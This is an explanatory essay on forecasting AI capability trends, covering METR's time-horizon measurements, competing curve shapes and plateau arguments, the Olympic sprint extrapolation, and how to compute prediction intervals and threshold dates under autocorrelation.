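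A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. This is shorter than the previous task set's 131 days since 2023, which suggests an acceleration, but longer than its 89 days since 2024, which suggests a slowdown. Both readings are doubtful because the tasks changed. January's revision altered the doubling time by 34 days without any change in the models, which is more than the difference of about 21 days in either comparison.

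The update also covers work that a program cannot easily score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at evaluation design, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these grades only rank models, so a forecaster must decide how far apart the grades are before fitting a slope to them.

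Poor results on judgment tasks would do little harm to a forecast if horizons on those tasks were shorter by a constant factor, because a horizon that is always one-tenth as long doubles just as fast. METR has found roughly this pattern, with similar exponential trends across the several fields it has compared. In a January post, Thomas Kwa notes that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software (METR 2026).

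Data from inside the companies suggest that the gap between measured horizons and horizons on real work is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons on employees' real work with METR-style horizons predicted from ECI scores. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would mean that real work lags by five doublings, or a year and a half at the new rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the predicted one between June and October. Four months is a very short series, and the comparison relies on a conversion from ECI instead of direct measurements. If the difference in growth persists, METR's slope cannot be used to predict when office work will be automated, even with a correction for the level.

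### How accurate the human hours are

METR treats each task's length as a known number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, instead carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through to the horizons and the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

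These results fit the distinction between a shift and a stretch. If METR's professionals are uniformly slow, every task length is overestimated by the same factor, and so is every horizon, but the slope is unaffected. The threshold date still moves. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which changes the date by about five months at 131 days per doubling, however distant the threshold is. A 10% error in the doubling time matters more with distance, adding about two months over five doublings and four months over ten.

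Failed human attempts also affect the level. A professional who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that, but METR ignores such attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting them raises horizons by 28–47%, according to ErnestScribbler. METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowers them, so it is hard to say whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

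An error that grows with task length is the more serious risk for a forecast. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. If the people who timed the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the shortest, the chart would understate growth between the two ends by one doubling. Overestimating the lengths of the long tasks that nobody timed would overstate growth. More attempts at short tasks would not fix either problem.

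Even if human time were measured perfectly, difficulty might not rise evenly with it. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they constrained never to slope downward. They fitted it to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

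The spline also predicted results better than METR's approach did on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian held back from fitting. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

If difficulty rises little with human time over some range of task lengths, steady progress can produce a sudden jump in the time horizon. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where nearly four doublings add only one unit in total. If models improve by one unit every four months, the true horizon rises from 2 minutes to 30 in four months. The next 15-fold increase takes about 16 months.

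METR's chart does not show this jump because its formula cannot represent a flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability from its results across all tasks, without using human completion times. After a simple rescaling, these ability scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. But the chart may be tracking ability, with labels in minutes that are inaccurate in the middle of the range.

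This matters most beyond the longest tasks in the data, where difficulty may not keep rising evenly with task length, as Nguyen and Fithian warned a month before METR's November update. If difficulty were flat between 30 and 450 hours, models would reach a one-month horizon soon after passing 30 hours. If it rose unusually steeply, a straight line through past horizons would predict a one-month horizon much too early.

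### Whether any scale has equal units

To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, an analyst needs a scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI capability, and that every available measure is related to capability without being identical to it and may distort it. Better tasks and more human timings would not remove this objection.

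A simple case shows how much depends on the scale. Suppose the time horizon doubles every year, starting at one hour, and β stays at 0.86. The same progress can then appear in three ways:

| Year | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since the start | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 77% |
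| 6 | 64 | 6 | 86% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings. On the test of 8-hour tasks, it speeds up until the middle of the table and then slows down. All three columns rank the models in the same order, so we cannot tell from the ranking which column shows the true pace.

METR had made a partial case for its scale in January, seven months before Lewis wrote. In Kwa's post, METR describes the time horizon as a way to turn test results into an intuitive measure of AI capability relative to people. Readers can understand an hour of skilled work even if they have no idea what 150 points on the ECI means. METR also concedes in the post that equal steps on the scale need not have equal consequences, since doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate.

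Human time makes the numbers interpretable but does not make the units equal. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is evidence of this even within METR's own tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark. These horizons vary with the human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model.

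Lewis's objection weakens claims about acceleration more than forecasts of a threshold date. If a forecaster predicts that models will succeed on half of METR's 167-hour tasks by a certain date, an evaluator could check the prediction without assuming that the scale has equal units. But the forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to draw the straight line, and the past data may not show which one to use. In Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), four growth curves fit METR's results about equally well but diverge sharply afterward.

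## Choosing the shape of the curve

The scale on which a forecaster fits a straight line determines the shape of the forecast, and a short series rarely shows which scale is right. Knowing more about the measure can narrow the choice, especially knowing whether it has a floor or a ceiling, and whether progress adds a fixed amount each year or multiplies by a fixed factor.

### Shapes for different measures

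Five families of curves cover most forecasts of AI capability.

| Shape | Formula | Suitable measures | Far into the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Scores without fixed limits, such as the ECI | Passes every limit |
| Straight line in logarithms (exponential) | log y = a + bt | Positive quantities without a ceiling, such as the time horizon | Keeps doubling at a steady pace |
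| S-curve | y = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Test scores between 0 and 100% | Levels off at C |
| Decay towards a floor | y = f + (s − f)e^(−kt) | Editing time, pretraining loss | Levels off at f |
| Faster than exponential | log y = a + bt + ct², with c above zero | Quantities whose doublings keep getting quicker | Outruns any exponential |

In the S-curve, C is the ceiling and m is the inflection point, the date at which y reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest. In the decay curve, f is the floor and s is the starting value.

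The MMLU scores mentioned earlier, about 44% in 2020 and 86% in 2024, show why a bounded score needs an S-curve. A straight line through them rises 10.5 points a year and passes the maximum of 100% about 16 months after the second score. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line when the forecaster plots the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The odds grew from 0.79 to 6.1, or by 67% a year. At that rate, the score reaches 91% after one more year and just under 95% after two, but takes more than five years to reach 99%. The ceiling can also be uncertain. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%.

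Faster-than-exponential growth is easy to miss at first. Suppose one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference of about five weeks. But infinitely many doublings take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the curve becomes infinite at that point. A real measure might follow the curve for a while, but it can't follow it that far.

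Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the time horizon to eventually grow faster than exponentially. They argue that a model able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks already has most of the skills it needs for tasks of several months. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. In the simplest hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so this result is only weak evidence against a milder acceleration.

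### A floor under editing time

Translated's editing times show how much a floor can matter. This example places the value of 3.5 seconds per word at the start of 2015 and 2.1 at the start of 2022. Placing both values later in their years would delay every date below by the same amount. A straight line through the two points falls by 0.2 seconds a year, reaching the 1-second target in mid-2027 and zero, which is impossible, in mid-2032.

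A decay towards a 1-second floor passes through the same two values. The excess over the floor shrinks from 2.5 seconds to 1.1 in seven years, halving about every 5.9 years. A third candidate is a constant percentage fall of 7% a year, which approaches zero.

| Shape | Largest gap from the line, 2015–2022 | Start of 2027 | Mid-2027 | Reaches 1.1 seconds | Reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
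| Straight line | none | 1.10 | 1.00 | start of 2027 | mid-2027 |
| Constant percentage fall | 0.09 | 1.46 | 1.41 | late 2030 | early 2032 |
| Decay to a 1-second floor | 0.14 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 2042 | never |

Over the period the data cover, the line and the floor curve never differ by more than 0.14 seconds, a gap that a change in the mix of translators or texts could easily hide. If editing times followed the floor curve exactly, a straight line fitted to the eight yearly values would still account for nearly 99% of their variation (R² = 0.987). That line would reach one second in early 2027, although the true curve never does. The "surprisingly linear" path that Translated found is therefore weak evidence that the trend will stay linear.

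The floor curve is the more plausible shape close to the target. As translations improve, fewer sentences need any correction, and each new engine has less correction time left to remove. If every generation removes the same fraction of the remaining correction time, the total decays towards the time it takes to read. The level of the floor is also an assumption. It could be 1.5 seconds, because Translated left out unedited sentences. With that floor, the curve still stays within 0.21 seconds of the line up to 2022 but never comes near the target.

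A current average from Translated would distinguish between these shapes better than closer study of the old averages. An average of about 1.1 seconds would favour the straight line, and one of about 1.6 seconds would favour a curve that levels off at one second.

A small bend in any series can become a large forecasting error. Suppose the true curve is a parabola and a forecaster draws a straight line through its first and last data points. If the line is extended by half the length of the data, its error is three times the error midway between those points. If it is extended by the full length, the error is eight times as large. With seven years of data, a barely visible bend of 0.1 seconds at the midpoint becomes an error of 0.8 seconds seven years after the last point.

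### Four curves through METR's data

The time horizon has no obvious ceiling, so its definition rules out fewer shapes. Moss tested four of them in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, but Moss estimated them together in a Bayesian analysis, which combines prior assumptions with data to give a probability for each possible answer.

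Each AI model in this analysis has an ability, and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, and it includes a random amount because tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating S-curve. If ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time that Moss estimated at 4.3 months. Under the quadratic and the fitted power law, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially.

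All four curves fitted about equally well. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted observations left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. But the curves give very different dates for when AI will have a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person one month or 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of an AI that can take over coding.

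| Shape of ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

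The gap between the linear and quadratic dates grows from 10 months at the first threshold to 31 months at the second. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, which take 4.3 months each on the linear curve and an average of 2.4 months each on the quadratic. Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is correct, so a forecaster who is unsure about the shape needs a wider interval than any single row gives, even before allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which Moss treated as exact.

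The score that Moss used tests how well a curve fills gaps within the period it covers. All four curves can do that and still give different forecasts. The data also contained almost no information about whether growth would become infinite at a fixed date. When Moss fitted a curve that does, the estimated date hardly moved from the prior assumption.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that there were fewer plausible curves than there appeared to be. The main analysis used only the newer task set, but METR also has earlier results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected this longer record to favour the straight line and a power law only slightly faster than exponential.

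Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. The longer record has a kink at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with faster growth afterwards, and a single smooth curve doesn't fit both parts well. Kwa's suggestion was reasonable, because bends are usually easier to see in a longer series, but it helps only if one process produced the whole series, and the kink is a reason to doubt that. Moss thinks the recent data alone is probably the better basis for a forecast.

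The power law could have shown either acceleration or a slowdown, and the data favoured acceleration. But the saturating curve, which must eventually slow down, fitted as well as the others. The evidence against a slowdown therefore depends partly on which types of curve the analyst considers.

The horizon's definition can change the dates as much as the curve's shape can. If the target is 80% success on a one-month task of average difficulty for its length, the linear curve gives February 2029. If the target is 80% success on a randomly chosen one-month task, it gives October 2030, because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. The same change delays the quadratic's date by only 11 months, from February 2028 to January 2029, because a curve that is speeding up takes less time to meet the stricter standard. Moss first thought that METR's published 80% horizons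 described tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew this after METR's statisticians explained that their method comes closer to describing a randomly chosen task.

### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth on this curve was already slowing, whereas METR had found an inflection point far in the future.

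The root-mean-square error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and about 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimize errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Errors on the newest models dominate when measured in minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes adds more than six times as much squared error as predicting double the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would be much larger.

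Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for the plateau. They divide a model's capability into a base part, which comes from pretraining and other ordinary training, and a reasoning part, which comes from training models to work through problems step by step:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much base capability and reasoning each contribute. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The fit places the inflection point for base capability in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and projects the one for reasoning in June 2026.

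A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because a new technology takes off as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced S-curves, whose product flattens after the last inflection point. In that idealized case, the growth rate can only fall as the components level off one by one. But METR's trend has become steeper since 2024, and Ge and colleagues' fitted model can reproduce this only because it includes reasoning as a new factor.

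When they replaced the two S-curves with exponentials, the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. This increase is not strong evidence for a plateau, because METR's plain exponential, which is the same two-part model with the reasoning part set to zero, scored 340. The much larger error must come from how they fitted the model, which aimed to predict successes on individual tasks, and not from the exponential shape.

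Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They call continued exponential growth plausible too, and say that later data should show which forecast is more accurate. Epoch AI has since compared eight curves on later data.

Later measurements are strong evidence against the simple S-curve. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which lies between the releases of o3 (94 minutes) and GPT-5 (138 minutes), so the curve should level off between about 3 and 4.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks was already 4.8 hours, though with a very wide interval. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By November 2026, according to Faisal, the best models had reached tasks of about a working week.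 METR had changed its tasks by then, but its January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, which would raise the top of the ceiling's range to about 7 hours.

The two-part model's forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026, so testing it required later data. The forecast also seems to have been much too low. A line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, at the original seven-month doubling time, reaches less than 7 hours in November 2026, and the two-part model should be below that line by then. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. That is less than half a working week of about 40 hours, so the slow exponential was too low as well.

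These results do not rule out a plateau at some higher level. An S-curve's early part is almost identical to an exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the data can then produce wildly different ceilings. If E is the value of the exponential that the S-curve follows at first, the S-curve's own value is

y = E / (1 + E/C)

When the exponential reaches 5 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is less than 5% below it, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is 0.5% below it. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, which is too wide to distinguish these ceilings from each other or from no ceiling. Even at its inflection point, the S-curve is only one doubling below the exponential.

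Ge and colleagues also expected growth to continue if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrived. The condition is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a supporter can attribute any continued growth to a new breakthrough. A forecaster can avoid this by naming in advance a ceiling, a date, and the developments that would count as a breakthrough.

### Women sprinters and the year 2156

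A falling straight line has no floor, however well it fits the data. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) fitted straight lines to a century of men's and women's winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The lines accounted for 79% and 88% of the variation, and more complicated curves did not fit significantly better. Women's times were falling faster than men's, so the lines crossed at the 2156 Games, with predicted winning times of 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788.

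Calling Bullshit's *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times* quotes Kenneth Rice's reply to a letter that extrapolated winning times linearly. Rice pointed out that the same method predicts times below zero in about 2636. A high school biology class in Texas objected that 104 years of data could not support a forecast several centuries ahead. Calling Bullshit also extended the men's line back to the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC and got a winning time of about 40 seconds. The article says the letter was probably a joke about the dangers of extrapolation.

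Choosing a different unit would also have changed the forecast. Rohrer (2024) points out in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap* that Whipp and Ward extended straight lines through running speeds, not times, in 1992. Speed is distance divided by time, so the two cannot both follow straight lines. If a forecaster draws straight lines in speed that match the height and steepness of the 2004 letter's lines in 2008, they cross in about 2247, some 90 years after the letter's lines do, and never produce a negative time.

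Five Olympic Games have taken place since the letter appeared. This table's projections after 2008 come from the slopes implied by the letter's figures.

| Games | Women, projected (s) | Women, actual (s) | Men, projected (s) | Men, actual (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 10.57 | 10.78 | 9.73 | 9.69 |
| 2012 | 10.50 | 10.75 | 9.69 | 9.63 |
| 2016 | 10.44 | 10.71 | 9.64 | 9.81 |
| 2020 (held in 2021) | 10.37 | 10.61 | 9.60 | 9.80 |
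| 2024 | 10.30 | 10.72 | 9.55 | 9.79 |

Winning times at the first three Games stayed within the letter's 95% intervals, so the lines seemed to work over a short period. But every women's champion was slower than projected, and when Calling Bullshit added those three results, the projected crossing moved more than 80 years later. By 2024, the women's line was off by 0.42 seconds and the men's by 0.24, more than the margins of 0.232 and 0.144 seconds that the letter gave for 2008. The gap between the champions narrowed from 1.09 seconds in 2008 to 0.93 in 2024, but more because the men's winning time rose than because the women's fell.

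A larger set of results would have shown the slowdown by 2004. One race every four years is a very small sample. Averaging the ten best times in each year gives 40 times as much data and a clearly bending curve. World records are also consistent with a slowdown. Rohrer calculates that the average gap between men's and women's records in Olympic running events grew from 10.2% in January 1990 to 11.2% in January 2024. *Expanding the Gap* (Hallam and Amorim, 2022) also describes a gap that narrowed during the twentieth century and then stabilized, with smaller shifts among the top 20 athletes since. Much of the slope of the women's line came from decades when the gap was still closing.

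## Fitting the line and stating its uncertainty

Even when the trend is linear, a short series gives only a rough estimate of its slope, and a small error in the slope can move the projected date by years. In the editing-time example, the straight line falls by 0.2 seconds a year and reaches one second in mid-2027. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster fitted this line to eight values, one for the start of each year from 2015 to 2022, and that the values typically lie 0.1 seconds from it.

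### How precisely eight points fix the slope

The typical miss, or residual scatter, is

s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2))

where n is the number of points. The formula divides by n − 2 because the fit has already used the data to choose two numbers, the height and the slope. A line through two points has no residuals at all, however noisy the measurements are.

The standard error of the slope is the amount by which the slope would typically vary if the same process produced the data again with fresh scatter:

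standard error of b = s / √S, where S is the sum of (t − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the mean date, so S measures how widely the dates are spread. In the example, the points lie 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 years on either side of mid-2018, so S is 42 and the standard error is 0.1/√42, or about 0.015 seconds a year.

The spread of the measurements over time matters more than their number. Eight measurements taken within one year would give the slope a standard error seven times as large as eight spread over seven years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applies the same principle to forecasts of cost from cumulative production, which are more accurate when production has grown unevenly.

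If the forecaster knew the true scatter, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the slope. But s is estimated from the same few points and can be much too small by chance. The probability that it is less than half the true scatter is 4% with eight points and 22% with four. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, t*, which depends on n − 2 and is 2.45 for eight points and 4.30 for four.

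With eight points, the slope is −0.2 ± 0.04. The table shows the interval for other series of yearly points with the same slope and scatter.

| Yearly points | S | t* | Slope (seconds a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12.71 | −0.2 ± 0.90 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.30 | −0.2 ± 0.19 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 2.78 | −0.2 ± 0.07 |
| 8 | 42 | 2.45 | −0.2 ± 0.04 |
| 12 | 143 | 2.23 | −0.2 ± 0.02 |
| 20 | 665 | 2.10 | −0.2 ± 0.01 |

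Fitting only the last four points, 2019 to 2022, gives an interval for the slope of about −0.39 to −0.01. That interval is five times as wide as the one from eight points. The shorter span of dates multiplies the width by 2.9, and the larger t* multiplies it by another 1.8.

### The range for a future measurement

A prediction interval is a range for a single future measurement. For a date d years from the middle of the data, it is

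height of the line ± t* × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

The 1 under the root represents the scatter of the new measurement, which more past data would not reduce. The 1/n represents the error in the line's height at the middle of the data. The d²/S represents the error in the slope, which tilts the line around that middle point and so causes an error that grows in proportion to the distance from it.

In mid-2018, the middle of the data, the 95% interval is ±0.26 seconds. By mid-2027 it widens to ±0.43, so the forecast of one second has a range of 0.57 to 1.43. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for 63% of the error variance in the 2027 forecast. With only the last four points, the 2027 interval is ±1.43 seconds, which includes both negative times and times slower than 2022's.

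Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes a prediction interval from a confidence interval, which gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the slope or the true height of the line. Leaving out the 1 under the root gives the confidence interval for the line's height, which is ±0.35 seconds in mid-2027. Future measurements will fall outside that band more than 5% of the time.

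A common shortcut ignores the error in the fitted line. Hitchcock's course slides, *STAT 520*, illustrate it with the average June temperature in Dubuque, Iowa. The forecast is 68.3 degrees and the scatter is 3.7, so the interval is 68.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about 61 to 76 degrees. Hitchcock notes that this is only approximate. The same shortcut would give ±0.20 seconds for the editing times in mid-2027, less than half the proper width. Chatfield warns that errors in the estimated parameters can matter in series of fewer than about 50 points, and nearly every AI capability series is shorter than that.

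Each interval also applies to only one date. A forecaster who publishes 95% intervals for each of the next five years has a more than 5% chance of missing at least once. If the misses were independent, the chance would be 23%. In practice it would be lower, because all five forecasts share the same slope error.

### From a slope to a date

The middle of the fitted line is at 2.8 seconds in mid-2018, 1.8 seconds above the one-second target. If the line falls by 0.238 seconds a year, the steep end of the slope interval, it reaches one second 7.6 years later, in early 2026. At the shallow end, 0.162 seconds a year, it takes 11.1 years, until about 2029.6. The range is lopsided, extending 1.4 years before the central date and 2.1 years after it.

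With four points, the lopsidedness becomes extreme. The shallowest slope in the interval is 0.0076 seconds a year, and at that rate, covering the remaining 1.4 seconds would take about 185 years.

These ranges consider only the slope. The line's height is uncertain too, and the threshold date is a ratio of two estimates, (target − a)/b, which makes an ordinary margin of error unreliable. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains a solution that the statistician Edgar Fieller worked out in the 1940s. It tests every possible date and keeps those at which the data cannot rule out that the true line is at the target:

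|height of the line − target| ≤ t* × s × √(1/n + d²/S)

With eight points, Fieller's method gives a range from January 2026 to August 2029, almost the same as the range given by the slope's uncertainty alone. With four points, the range is from the end of 2023 to 2205.

The interval has two ends only if the slope differs significantly from zero, meaning by more than t* standard errors. The four-point series barely meets this condition. If its scatter were 0.104 seconds instead of 0.1, the interval would have no latest date, because the data could no longer rule out a flat line that never reaches the target. At a scatter of 0.11, the result from Fieller's method includes every date after late 2023 and every date before about 1900. It includes the early dates because the true line might slope upwards, in which case it passed one second long ago.

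The usual alternative, the delta method, gives a tidier answer because it approximates the ratio by a linear function of the two estimates, which always produces a symmetric, finite interval. It works well with eight points, giving mid-2027 plus or minus 1.8 years. With four points it gives plus or minus 6.8 years, or roughly September 2020 to April 2034. This interval leaves out most of the dates that the data allow, and it starts when the fitted line was still at almost 2.4 seconds.

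According to a theorem Franz describes, any method that always gives a finite interval for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount, unless the denominator is safely away from zero. A cleverer formula therefore will not help. Publishing a date only when Fieller's interval is finite does not solve the problem either, because the intervals selected this way can have much less than 95% confidence. If the slope is this uncertain, the forecaster can still state the earliest plausible date and say that the data give no latest date.

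### When one year's error carries into the next

The formulas so far assume that each year's error is independent of the others, but in capability data the errors are often related. If an unusual mix of texts makes editing slow one year, much of that mix may remain the next year, and neighbouring residuals will then resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation.

Suppose errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.5, errors two years apart 0.25, and so on. The standard error of the slope of an eight-point line is then about 30% larger than it would be with independent errors. The fitted line also follows the drifting errors, so the residual scatter comes out about 20% too small. Together, these effects make the real standard error about 1.6 times the calculated one. Collecting more points within the same years would help little, because each new point would mostly duplicate the information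 in its neighbours.

In a random walk with drift, the errors never fade:

y(next) = y(now) + average step + shock

In a random walk, the random part of each step is called a shock, and it permanently shifts every later value. A series that scatters around a fixed line instead returns to that line after a bad year.

To forecast h steps ahead, the forecaster starts at the last measurement and adds h times the average past step. As Nau points out in *Notes on the random walk model*, that average is simply the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. If there are m past steps and the shocks have variance σ², the forecast can go wrong in two ways:

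- The h future shocks add up, with a total variance of hσ².
- The estimated average step contains the average of the m past shocks, which has variance σ²/m. Multiplying the step by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives h²σ²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

forecast variance = σ²(h + h²/m)

In the example, m is 7 and mid-2027 is 5.5 steps after the last point. If the yearly steps scatter by 0.1 seconds, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.1 × √(5.5 + 4.3), or 0.31 seconds. The multiplier is again 2.45, this time because estimating one average from seven steps leaves six degrees of freedom. The interval is therefore ±0.77 seconds.

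| | Independent errors around a line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (seconds a year) | −0.24 to −0.16 | −0.29 to −0.11 |
| Interval at the start of 2023 | ±0.31 | ±0.26 |
| Interval in mid-2027 | ±0.43 | ±0.77 |
| Interval at the start of 2032 | ±0.57 | ±1.21 |
| Dates when one second is inside the interval | August 2025 to early 2030 | early 2025 to late 2034 |

The random walk gives a narrower interval than the line one year ahead, because it starts from the latest measurement and little can have changed since then. By mid-2027, its interval is nearly twice as wide as the line's.

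The comparison uses 0.1 for both the scatter around a line and the scatter of yearly steps. These are different quantities, but the two kinds of series would look much alike. A random walk whose yearly steps scatter by 0.1 typically leaves residuals of about 0.08 around a fitted line. An analyst who treated those residuals as independent errors would report the slope as ±0.03, but its true standard error is about three times as large.

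In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived this forecast variance for technology costs. They used the logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. Of the 66 cost series they collected, 53 had a statistically significant improvement. Many had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few for a standard test to show whether a series returns to a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk partly because it forecast more accurately in their tests on past data, especially over short periods.

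Shocks in AI may also last, because developers usually build on their best existing system, so an unexpectedly good model raises the starting point for its successors. A fixed line implies that progress after such a model will be slower than usual until the trend catches up. That makes sense if the model only looked good because of a lucky test result, but not if it was actually better. A real series probably contains both kinds of error, and eight points are too few to estimate the proportions.

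If the errors are mostly in the measurements, the random-walk forecast is too sensitive to them. If a quirk of the data makes the last editing time 0.1 seconds too high, the random-walk forecast for mid-2027 rises by 0.18 seconds, because the error affects both the starting point and the average step. The fitted line's forecast rises by only 0.09 seconds.

Translated's published values are yearly averages. Farmer and Lafond note that averaging a random walk over each year makes its successive steps correlated, even when the underlying shocks are independent. The correlation is about a quarter when each average covers many small shocks. Their adjusted formula, which they describe as only approximate for series this short, widens the mid-2027 interval from ±0.77 to roughly ±0.90 seconds.

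*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a lecture note, reports that most economists think intervals around a fixed line are too optimistic, especially for distant dates. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman on his blog Hyndsight, lists four sources of error: random scatter, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and the possibility that the process will change. Most software counts only the scatter. When Hyndman and his colleagues tested one common family of forecasting methods on held-out data, the nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of the outcomes. The random-walk formula accounts for scatter and for error in the estimated parameters, but not for a wrong choice of curve or a later change in slope.

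### Why a close fit proves little

Forecasters often support a trend line by citing its R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the line accounts for. The line in the example has an R² of 0.97, but a line fitted to a random walk with the same average step and shocks of 0.1 seconds would typically have an R² of about 0.98. The close fit therefore doesn't show which of the two intervals for mid-2027 is right.

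A line can appear to fit well even when there is no trend. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) fitted straight lines to random walks with an average step of zero. The lines had an R² of around 0.44, which was no lower for longer series. A random walk tends to wander away from its starting point, so a line fitted to it looks like a trend. Nelson and Kang found that the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend, and that a standard correction for autocorrelation removed only part of the bias.

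The same thing happens when an analyst compares two series. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and tested whether one helped to explain the other. The test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gave one about three-quarters of the time. To keep false alarms at 5%, a researcher would have needed an estimate 11.2 standard errors from zero, instead of about 2. With five unrelated series as explanatory variables, the average R² rose to 0.59 and the false-alarm rate to 96%.

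Nearly everything in AI has been rising, and two rising series will usually correlate whether or not one drives the other. A correlation between a capability measure and computing power, investment or another benchmark therefore does not by itself show a causal link.

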